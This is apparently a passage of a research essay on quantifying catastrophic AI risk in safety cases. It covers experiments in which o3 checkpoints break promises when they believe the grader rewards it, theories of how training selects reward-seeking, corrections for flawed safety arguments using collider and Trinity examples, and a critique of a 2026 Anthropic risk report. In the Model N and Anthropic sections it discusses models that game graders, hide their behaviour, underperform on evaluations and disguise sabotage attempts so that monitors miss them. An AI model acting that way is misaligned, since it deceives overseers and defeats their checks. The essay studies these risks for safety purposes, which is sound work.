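Højmark and colleagues studied models' motives without reading their reasoning or internal activity. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a sincerely helpful model behave the same way if the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

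Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The first copy should keep the promise more often if the model cares about its developer's wishes, and the second should if the model seeks reward.

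The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

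The same trend appeared, on average, in 14 coding tests that mostly had nothing to do with honesty. In each test, the grader and another party, such as the users, preferred different styles of code. As training went on, the models increasingly used the grader's preferred style. When neither party was the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

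This is good evidence by Russo and Williamson's standard. The researchers changed one belief and the behaviour changed, which is difference-making, and the belief is part of a plausible mechanism. The results also show a specific way Claim 3.3 could fail. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to its developer's wishes when there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool.

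It is unclear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always makes models more reward-seeking. But one failed replication, done as part of a training course, doesn't refute the original result, and the two models' training may have differed in ways that matter.

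None of these percentages is close to being a probability of catastrophe. The 87% is how often an unfinished model broke a promise in one coding test, after researchers had taught it that the grader would approve. To estimate the probability of the harm event from that figure, the developer would need to know how much reward-seeking survives safety training, how often Model N would believe that a grader rewards something dangerous, and how often acting on that belief would kill 1,000 people. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. They also found that models sometimes recognise the set-up as a test and choose the answer they think the evaluators want.

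### Towards a theory of training

Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path because they have a theory of its motion. Some researchers hope for a comparable theory of how training changes a model's motives. They usually start from an analogy with natural selection. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thought spreads in training to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected.

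*Physics of RL*, a post on the same theme, puts this into a mathematical toy model. It resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, with several additions. Let *p* be the share of a model's attempts in which it reasons about how to get reward, *r* the average reward for those attempts, and *s* the average reward for the others. The plain equation is

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *s*).

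If *r* − *s* stays at 0.1 and *p* starts at one in a million, reward-seeking takes about 138 units of training time to reach half of all attempts. If *p* starts at one in a billion, it takes about 207 units. A pattern that starts a thousand times rarer therefore takes only 50% longer to reach that level. If the equation is even roughly right, a developer can't take much comfort from a pattern being extremely rare before training.

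In the toy model, attempts without reasoning about reward can also improve, and what the AI learns in one environment partly carries over to others. Training in other environments does little to reinforce a trick that works in only one, but it does reinforce thinking about reward, which is useful in almost all of them. The author hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to dominate, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

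This theory works more like the wheel with two halves than like Poincaré's, because a single threshold separates training that ends in reward-seeking from training that doesn't. Suppose training takes 1,000 environments to produce reward-seeking if one attempt in a million is reward-seeking at the start, and 10,000 if one in 100 million is. A developer that uses 3,000 environments and knows only that the starting share is between those two values can't tell whether training will end in reward-seeking. Even if the theory were exact, the probability would still come from the developer's uncertainty about the starting share.

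The author doesn't take the details of the toy model too seriously and admits that it makes strong and unrealistic assumptions, such as that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not. The author hopes that most small details of training won't matter, so that a few measurable quantities determine the result. Similarly, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Whether training works this way is an open question.

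Other researchers start from measurements. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe changes in gene frequency, to track traits that spread in training although the reward doesn't target them. In the simplest case, the change in a trait's average value is the trait's covariance with fitness divided by average fitness. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and training gives these answers a weight, or fitness, of 1.2 and the others 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 and the average weight is 1, so flattery rises from 50% to 60%. This happens even if the flattering answers scored higher only because they were also more accurate.

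The paper uses the equation for accounting. The equation shows which part of a change came from selection, but only after someone has measured the covariance. It can't predict how a trait will spread in a model that nobody has trained yet.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more ambitious framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait rather than treat its symptoms. The researchers checked the framework on different training pipelines and models. It predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, which agrees with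 the hypothesis in *Physics of RL*.

A framework like this could eventually improve the 1% figure in Model N's tree, because a developer could measure the pressures in its own training and estimate which traits they will favour. But the framework describes how common a trait becomes in a model's behaviour, and a dangerous goal could matter even if it affected only one response in a billion. The developer would also have to think of a trait before measuring it, a weakness this approach shares with the fault tree.

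Changes in scale are a problem for all of these theories, but they are also where a theory could be most useful. *Physics of RL* argues that reward-seeking is always rewarded in training, which assumes the model is intelligent enough to work out what the grader rewards. The same training might therefore produce reward-seekers only above a certain level of capability. A good theory could predict this change from experiments on small models, before it appeared in the lineage. It would also have to predict the capability level at which the change happens, and if that is Model N's level, none of the developer's earlier models could have confirmed the prediction.

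## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

The tree for Model N gave a probability of 1 in 10,000, but that number applies only if the tree is right. The developer might have left out a pathway, misunderstood how training works or made an arithmetic mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for such mistakes and why they matter most when the calculated risk is tiny.

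Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things together is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

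P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Say the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and there is a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

This total is ten thousand times the report's figure, and 99.99% of it comes from the possible flaw. Better data that lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total. A proof that the catastrophe was impossible would also barely change it, if the proof had the same chance of being flawed.

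A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion. P(X | not A) is the probability someone should assign to the catastrophe after learning that the argument is flawed but not what the flaw is.

The correction hardly affects larger risks. With the same chance of a flaw, a calculated risk of 10% would become 9.991%. A flaw can mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one, but a calculated risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion.

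The total risk in any safety case is therefore at least as large as the second term. Buhl and colleagues' sketch had a limit of 10⁻⁷ per year. A developer whose argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed could meet that limit only if the risk given a flaw was below 1 in 10,000. The risk calculated from Model N's tree was exactly at its own limit, so almost any allowance for error puts the total over that limit. With a 5% chance of a flaw and a 1% risk if there is one, the total is about 6 in 10,000.

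### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid, the theory is the law of gravity. The model applies it to the case, for example by including the Sun and some of the planets, and the calculations work out the result. If T means that the theory is adequate for the purpose, M that the model is, and C that the calculations are correct, then

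P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

assuming that slips in calculation are independent of the rest. With probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has about a 1.2% chance of being flawed, mostly because of the model.

Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and he was wrong because of an error in his theory. He based the estimate on how fast the Earth was cooling, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

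Ord and colleagues chose Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, as their example of an error in the model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, which they blamed on the designers overlooking reactions involving lithium-7. This usual explanation is false, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024) in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Modern calculations at two American weapons laboratories show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. The real cause may never be known. Bravo is still a good example of experts getting a dangerous experiment badly wrong, but seventy years later nobody can say with confidence which kind of error it was.

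A longer argument is more likely to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. One analysis used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

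People can also misread a correct result. The same analysis concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) pointed out the mistake. A yearly risk of 2 in a billion would add up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

For Model N, the theory is the developer's beliefs about how training shapes goals, and it is probably the weakest part of the argument. The tree is the model, and it would be wrong if its list of pathways were incomplete. The calculations include the software that graded a million test runs.

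### The Trinity test

Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists considered whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might make more nuclei fuse, until the reaction had spread around the world. The physicists had no earlier nuclear explosions from which to estimate how often this would happen.

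Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air with the rate at which electrons would radiate the energy away. The fire could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed values that favored ignition. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was thinner at extremely high temperatures, but reaching them would take far larger bombs than anyone was then considering. Even then, light colliding with electrons in the hot air would carry off additional energy.

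This last effect gave the argument a second margin of safety, although this relied on much of the same physics. The project's official history mentions a more independent argument, that matter throughout the observable universe is generally stable. If fusion spread that easily, astronomers might expect to see it elsewhere.

The 1946 report gives no probability. The physicist Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that the test would have been called off if the risk had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly less. Kent could find no calculation that would produce that figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) nevertheless names the probability of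 losing control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant", after a story it calls apocryphal.

If the physics was right, the probability was essentially zero, so nearly all the risk came from the chance that the argument was wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller seem to have understood this. They mentioned that the air might burn in some less simple way, and recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the end of their report with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI thought the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and released it despite writing that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

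### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was built to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody had ever observed.

CERN's safety panel had a second argument, which did use frequencies. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC's collisions release. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² such rays had struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two main detectors were each expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the equivalent of the whole experiment had already happened about 100,000 times on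 Earth and about 10³¹ times across the visible universe. By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless repetitions would put the risk of one more below about 3 in 100,000, and 10³¹ would put it below about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

But the cosmic-ray collisions weren't exact repetitions of those at the LHC. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the Earth, while one made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, addressed this with a series of arguments, each of which assumed that the one before had failed.

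The first safety argument was that black holes would evaporate. If they don't, most would start out with an electric charge, and the Earth or the Sun would slow down and trap the charged ones that cosmic rays make. Since the Earth and the Sun still exist, these black holes must be harmless. This second argument wouldn't apply to a black hole that lost its charge, but losing charge relies on much the same quantum principles as evaporation. If those principles are wrong, the black hole probably keeps its charge, so the second argument probably still holds if the first fails for that reason.

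Giddings and Mangano then assumed that black holes were both stable and neutral. How fast one would grow depends on the distance at which extra dimensions of space start to change how gravity behaves. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to damage the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars called white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. Together, these arguments cover every possible distance, and both apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

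For this worst case, the evidence was much narrower than 10³¹ repetitions. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), it depended on eight particular white dwarfs. CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on evaporation, while the 2008 report relied mainly on cosmic rays. The switch strengthened the case, but it also suggests the earlier argument was less conclusive than it had seemed.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. This may be a fair statement of what follows from the physics, but it isn't credible as a total probability, which has to include the chance that the argument is flawed. Even if that chance were one in a billion, and the risk given a flaw were also one in a billion, the total would be 10⁻¹⁸.

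### Cosmic rays for AI

Cosmic rays were such useful evidence about the LHC's safety because they had already caused many collisions at energies above the LHC's. Model N's 12 predecessors are more like the earlier, weaker colliders, because none of them had reached Model N's capability level.

A weaker collider's safe record can be good evidence that a stronger one is safe if physicists have a theory that the danger falls as energy rises. They had one for strangelets. Higher-energy collisions are at least as hot and contain a lower density of the particles that strangelets need, and Ellis and colleagues compare making a strangelet in this heat to making an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC's harmless record was therefore even stronger evidence of safety for the LHC. Nobody has a comparable theory that AI models become less dangerous as they become more capable.

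Human experts may be the closest parallel to cosmic rays. If Model N's new ability is to replace scarce weapons experts, thousands of people have had that ability for decades and very few have misused it. But these experts took years to train and mostly work under supervision, whereas millions of people could consult Model N at once. This difference matters as much as the difference in speed between black holes made by cosmic rays and those made by a collider, and there is no evidence like the survival of white dwarfs to make up for it.

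Another company's model at the same capability level would be a closer match for Model N, but one exists only if Model N's developer isn't the first to reach that level. If the other model had been in wide use for a year, the developer could learn a lot from its record, although the two models might have different training and safeguards.

Physicists also have to redo their safety argument for each new level of collider energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did this in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. The most energetic cosmic rays exceed that level, so physicists could still base the argument on natural collisions.

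### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has a firm source for P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit this, and work backwards from the risk people would accept. If 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable, the probability of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a 1 in 10,000 chance that the LHC's safety argument was flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume it was that low without a further argument.

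A physicist could reasonably defend a very low value for P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Even without that argument, a disaster would require extra dimensions of the right kind and black holes that form, don't evaporate and lose their charge. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that not dropping a pencil seems just as risky as dropping it, because there is no plausible way for dropping it to destroy the world. P(X | not A) therefore depends on how plausible a route to disaster remains if the safety argument is wrong. Model N's new capability provides such a route, which makes a very low value harder to defend. The developer will have to rely on rough expert judgement, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that this is normal in risk management when doing nothing is also a choice.

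The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate too. Ord and colleagues start from the retraction rate for biomedical papers, which was about 6 in 100,000. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Biomedical papers are a doubtful reference class for a safety case. Physicists may make fewer errors than biologists, and some retractions are due to fraud, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The conclusion still holds for a wide range of values. In the original example, even the lowest of these rates gives a total of about 6 in 10 million, which is over 600 times the report's one in a billion.

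AI risk reports would be a better reference class, but Anthropic has published only a handful. It has already changed one rating because of the overlooked contractor platforms, which suggests a flaw rate far above 1 in 1,000. But Anthropic doubted that this flaw had raised the actual risk, so P(X | not A) may be low even if flaws are common.

### Doubts about the correction

The correction could itself be wrong, and so could any correction to it. Ord and colleagues accept this but deny that it makes their method useless. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should use the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they should use one in 100,000. The average is about one in a million, still a thousand times the report's figure. Even endless rounds of doubt can add little. If each round adds a thousandth as much as the one before, all the later rounds together raise the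 total by only about 0.1%.

The rounds may not always shrink like this, and the collider debate went through several. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is biased evidence, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. They proposed using the Earth's formation date instead, reasoning that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year.

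Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their argument contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date is no evidence about the rate. Kent's own 2003 paper misstated one of the risk bounds by a factor of two, which Kent corrected in 2015.

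### Independent arguments

Adding a second argument can reduce the risk from flaws much more than improving the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk is 1% when both are flawed, flaws add 10⁻⁸ to the total risk, compared with 10⁻⁵ for a single argument. But if the second argument is flawed in a tenth of the cases where the first is, they add 10⁻⁶. Kent warned of this problem in the case of RHIC, where the astronomical bounds relied on some theoretical assumptions of their own. Safety arguments about AI are at least as likely to share premises.

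Giddings and Mangano's layers are a good way to look for such links. A developer could do the same by asking whether Model N's filters and monitoring would still work if the model had a dangerous goal that every test had missed.

Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and having a team of devil's advocates challenge the team that assesses the risk. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had called for a devil's advocate because scientists normally ignore unlikely hypotheses, and even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the Earth is at stake. METR partly plays this role for Anthropic, although it has relied on some of the same evidence as the company.

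Ord and colleagues also suggest checking an argument's predictions about smaller, more frequent failures. Suppose Model N's tree implies that monitoring will catch about five serious attempts at sabotage in the first million runs after release. If it catches fifty, the developer has good reason to distrust the tree while there is still time to withdraw the model.

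## Combining the evidence and stating the result

Model N's developer has three kinds of evidence about whether the model has a dangerous goal: a million clean test runs, 12 harmless earlier models and some knowledge of how Model N was trained. The developer can combine them by starting with the odds of a dangerous goal based on one kind and multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio for each further finding.

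The starting odds can come from the earlier models. By Laplace's rule, after 12 models without a dangerous goal, the thirteenth has a 1 in 14 chance of having one, or odds of 1 to 13. The doubts about the lineage still apply, so these odds are a convenient starting point rather than a measurement.

The first finding is that the model did nothing suspicious in a million test runs. Suppose a model with a dangerous goal is only a twentieth as likely as a harmless one to produce that result. The ratio isn't stronger, even with so many runs, because a dangerous model that behaved well in one test while waiting for a better opportunity would probably do the same in the others.

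The second finding is mechanistic. The developer's staff read the reasoning that Model N wrote during training and found no sign of a dangerous goal. They think this is a tenth as likely for a model that has one. If the two findings are independent, the odds become

1/13 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/2,600,

which is a probability of about 0.04%.

### When both findings share an assumption

Both ratios assume that Model N can't hide its behaviour. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it can, and that a dangerous model with this ability would pass both checks as easily as a harmless one. The combined likelihood ratio is then

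0.95 × 1/200 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.055, or about 1/18.

The odds are now about 1 to 237, a probability of 0.42%. That is eleven times the first answer, although the findings are the same and the developer is still 95% sure of the assumption.

More evidence of the same kind would hardly help. The second finding looked as if it would lower the credence tenfold, but with the shared assumption it lowers it only from 0.74% to 0.42%. A weaker finding that doesn't depend on the assumption is worth much more:

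| Evidence | Credence that Model N has a dangerous goal |
|---|---|
| Earlier models only | 7.1% |
| Both findings, treated as independent | 0.04% |
| Both findings, with a 5% chance that the model can hide its behaviour | 0.42% |
| The same, plus any number of further findings that share the assumption | At least 0.38% |
| The same two findings, plus one with a ratio of 1/5 that doesn't share it | 0.08% |

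The extra finding in the last row might come from a detector that reads the model's internal activity, provided the model can't control that activity. The developer could also study the assumption itself. If this work lowered the estimated chance that the model can hide its behaviour from 5% to 1%, the credence would fall to 0.11%.

The assumption also affects how well the safeguards would work. In the earlier tree, a dangerous model had a 50% chance of trying to cause the harm event within a year, and filters and monitoring had a 10% chance of failing to stop it. With a credence of 0.04% that Model N is dangerous, the yearly risk is about 1 in 52,000, well within the limit of 1 in 10,000. But in the second calculation, if Model N is dangerous, there is a 91% chance that it is good at hiding things, because a dangerous model that was bad at hiding things would probably have failed a check.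 If such a model can also get past the safeguards, the yearly risk is about 1 in 520. The shared assumption then makes the risk about a hundred times higher, which puts it over the limit and changes the decision.

Counting the same evidence twice can also make the figure too low. The 12 earlier models are evidence that the developer's training method works. If the developer has already used them to set the starting odds, it can't also cite the method's good record as a reason to multiply those odds by a further 1/10.

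### How Anthropic combined its evidence in August 2026

Anthropic's August report is a real combination of this kind, done mostly in words. Its misalignment section first sets aside two kinds of risk. One is harm through pathways other than the eight on Anthropic's list, and the other is misalignment that a person or an AI system caused on purpose. Anthropic divided the remaining risk into three parts:

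total = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent.

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists. The two unknown kinds count only if they are severe, meaning that they could contribute to one of the eight pathways. Each part is in turn a product of three factors, which Anthropic rated as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Harm if it occurs | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
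|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, allowing for how likely it is (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

thezvi calls the division an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the parts. That undersells it a little, because it lets critics say which part they dispute. But nobody can multiply "very unlikely" by a blank and by "somewhat likely". If "very unlikely" means 1%, safeguards work 60% of the time and unmitigated pervasive misalignment always ends in catastrophe, the second row alone contributes a 0.4% chance of catastrophe. If it ends in catastrophe one time in a thousand, the row contributes 0.0004%. Anthropic's words are compatible with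 both.

The rating for Claim 3 itself combines four ratings. Anthropic considered unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately misaligned models, "somewhat unlikely" given the training processes it used, and "unlikely" given its alignment assessment. It combined these into a rating of "very unlikely", which is stronger than any of the four.

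That step is valid if the four lines of evidence are independent enough. Suppose that, for someone who began at 50%, "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. Together, the four lines lower the probability to about 0.6% if they are independent, but only to 15% if they are all right or wrong together.

At least three of the four lines of evidence depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic defines these as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and control models. Earlier models' clean records are reassuring only if those models couldn't hide a goal. The experiments are reassuring because the misaligned models they produced were easy to spot. The alignment assessment has to work even on a model that may be trying to pass it.

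Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that this evidence comes from evaluations. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those evaluations and underperform, so the evidence partly relies on the claim being true.

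Anthropic rated Claim 1 "unlikely" to be false and Claim 3 "very unlikely" to be false. These ratings are consistent. In the example of Model N, the assumption had a 5% chance of failing, but the credence in a dangerous goal was only 0.42%, because most models that could hide a dangerous goal don't have one. The stronger rating, however, needs a fairly low starting probability of a dangerous goal, which is hard to defend for a model at a new capability level.

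Claim 5, about safeguards, depends on Claim 1 too. For reversible harms that arise inside the company, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would have to try many times, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then step in. Suppose the model tries 20 times, half the attempts happen under monitoring, and monitors catch 30% of those. The chance of catching at least one is

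1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.3)²⁰ = 96%.

If the model disguises its attempts so well that monitors catch only 1% of the ones they see, the chance falls to about 10%. thezvi also objects that the attempts might look like the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates. Monitors could then flag an attempt without anyone realising what it was.

The problem of dependence is most obvious in Claim 6, which concerns what would happen if a model did have unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi replies that such misalignment must have got past everything Anthropic did to find it, so the safeguards would probably miss it too. Claim 6 should therefore be judged on the assumption that Claim 1 is false, or at least much less certain than it looks. A rating of "somewhat likely" seems optimistic on that assumption.

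Anthropic also made an argument that does not depend only on covert capabilities. It argued that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through one of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't able to. This is a good reason to worry less about a model that is mostly honest but occasionally goes wrong. It will stop applying once a model can get all those things right, which is most likely to happen with the first model at a new capability level.

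Two more claims deal with the risks that Anthropic set aside at the start. Claim 7 is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning roughly that the eight pathways cover what could go wrong. thezvi accepts the list as plausible but objects to treating it as a sample of all dangers. Anthropic designed its defences for these eight pathways, so their success there is weak evidence that they would work against a pathway not on the list. For the same reason, researchers test AI models on questions that weren't in the training data.

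Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". As thezvi points out, the total risk must then be at least "low", since a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic attributed its overall rating of "low" to increased uncertainty, but its rating for Claim 8 had already ruled out "very low". If the ratings had been numbers, adding them up would have revealed this.

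The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review raised the concern that Anthropic might in effect be training its models to do well on the alignment assessment. This criticism is useful, but a favourable review from Claude would add little, because it could be trusted only if the models had no hidden goals. Human reviewers avoid this problem if they can see the evidence for themselves. Jurkovic and colleagues had little such access, but they expect different terms for future reviews.

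### Expert estimates and simulation

A calculation about Model N's goals doesn't cover the risk that people will misuse it. For misuse, the developer could use the method of Murray and colleagues, which starts with the risk without AI. Experts estimate how a model's score on an indicator, such as a benchmark, would change each part of that risk, and a simulation combines their estimates.

Suppose that five groups want to use a biological weapon, that each makes an attempt once in five years, and that an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 or more people. The yearly risk without Model N is

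5 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.1%.

If the experts think Model N would double the number of attempts and make each one five times as likely to succeed, the risk becomes 1%. The model would then add 0.9 percentage points, which is 90 times its limit of 1 in 10,000.

The starting figure has some historical support because, as Murray and colleagues note, the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. The factors of two and five are much harder to support. Experts have to judge what a benchmark score means for real attackers, and when a model reaches a new level, they have never seen anyone use a model with such a score. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, because so few people know both AI and the field in question. That would save time, but if the language models learned from the same sources as the experts, they might make the same mistakes.

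Murray and colleagues observe that high confidence in a safety case's main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. If a case needs ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, it should be only about 90% sure of the whole case. They also observe that simple methods for combining claims often wrongly assume that the arguments are independent. They think their own method can still support confident conclusions, because it carries the experts' ranges through to the result.

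The final range should be wider if the errors are linked so that they tend to go in the same direction. Suppose a risk is the product of three quantities, each of which could be ten times higher or lower than its best estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and under the usual statistical assumptions the estimated product could be about 54 times too high or too low (10 to the power √3). If one mistaken belief, say about how much the new capability helps beginners, pushes all three estimates in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of 1,000. A simulation that draws the three quantities separately will produce the narrower range even when the errors are linked.

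### Ways to state the result

The developer could publish its conclusion about Model N's goals in several forms:

| Form | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Single figure | "The probability of a dangerous goal is 0.42%." |
| Range | "The probability is between 0.11% and 1.5%." |
| Conditional figures | "It is 0.04% if the model cannot hide its behaviour and 7% if it can. We think there is a 5% chance that it can." |
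| Verbal rating | "The risk is low." |
| No probability | "These are our safeguards, and these events would make us withdraw the model." |

A single figure is the easiest to use. The developer can compare it with a limit, and people can later check whether the developer's figures tend to be too low, though checking very small probabilities takes an impractical number of forecasts. But 0.42% looks like the result of a measurement, and a reader can't tell that nearly all of it comes from one guess.

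The range in the table comes from letting that guess vary between 1% and 20%. It better reflects how little the developer knows, and the theory of imprecise probability gives it a formal meaning. But readers still can't see from the range what the uncertainty is about. They might assume that more test runs would narrow it, when the developer would have to learn more about the model's ability to hide things.

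Conditional figures are the most useful to readers. A critic who thinks there is a 20% chance that the model can hide its behaviour can work out a probability of about 1.5% without redoing the assessment. If researchers discover a year later that the model can hide its behaviour, readers will already know which figure to use. But readers may quote the 0.04% and drop the condition. The developer also has to know which assumptions matter, and the correction for flawed arguments has to cover any that nobody noticed.

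Verbal ratings are the usual choice. If the evidence can't distinguish 0.1% from 1%, a word avoids suggesting that it can. But words are hard to combine when a conclusion needs several steps, as in the August report, because there is no agreed rule for adding or multiplying them. Murray and colleagues describe a compromise by Wisakanto and colleagues, who use bands of likelihood that are defined by odds and span orders of magnitude. If "low" meant 0.1% to 1% and "very low" meant 0.01% to 0.1%, Model N would be rated "very low" with independent findings and "low" with the shared assumption. Readers would know that the word had changed because the estimate had risen about tenfold.

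A developer might also decide that no probability is worth stating. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) offers some support for this. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But it treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

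Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and how to investigate misalignment incidents. A developer can carry these out and outsiders can inspect them, whether or not anyone agrees on a number. The guidelines also apply during training, which makes sense if a model can do harm before its release.

OpenAI gives a good reason to distrust a figure carried over from the previous level. If each level brings new complexity, the developer has to re-estimate the 5% chance that Model N can hide its behaviour, and everything that depends on it. But this is a weaker reason to give no figure at all. A developer that releases Model N has judged the risk acceptable, and without a figure nobody can tell whether it would have made the same judgement at 0.04% as at 4%. Publishing conditional figures alongside the safeguards and the conditions for withdrawal seems the best of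 these options.

### Limited release as a source of frequencies

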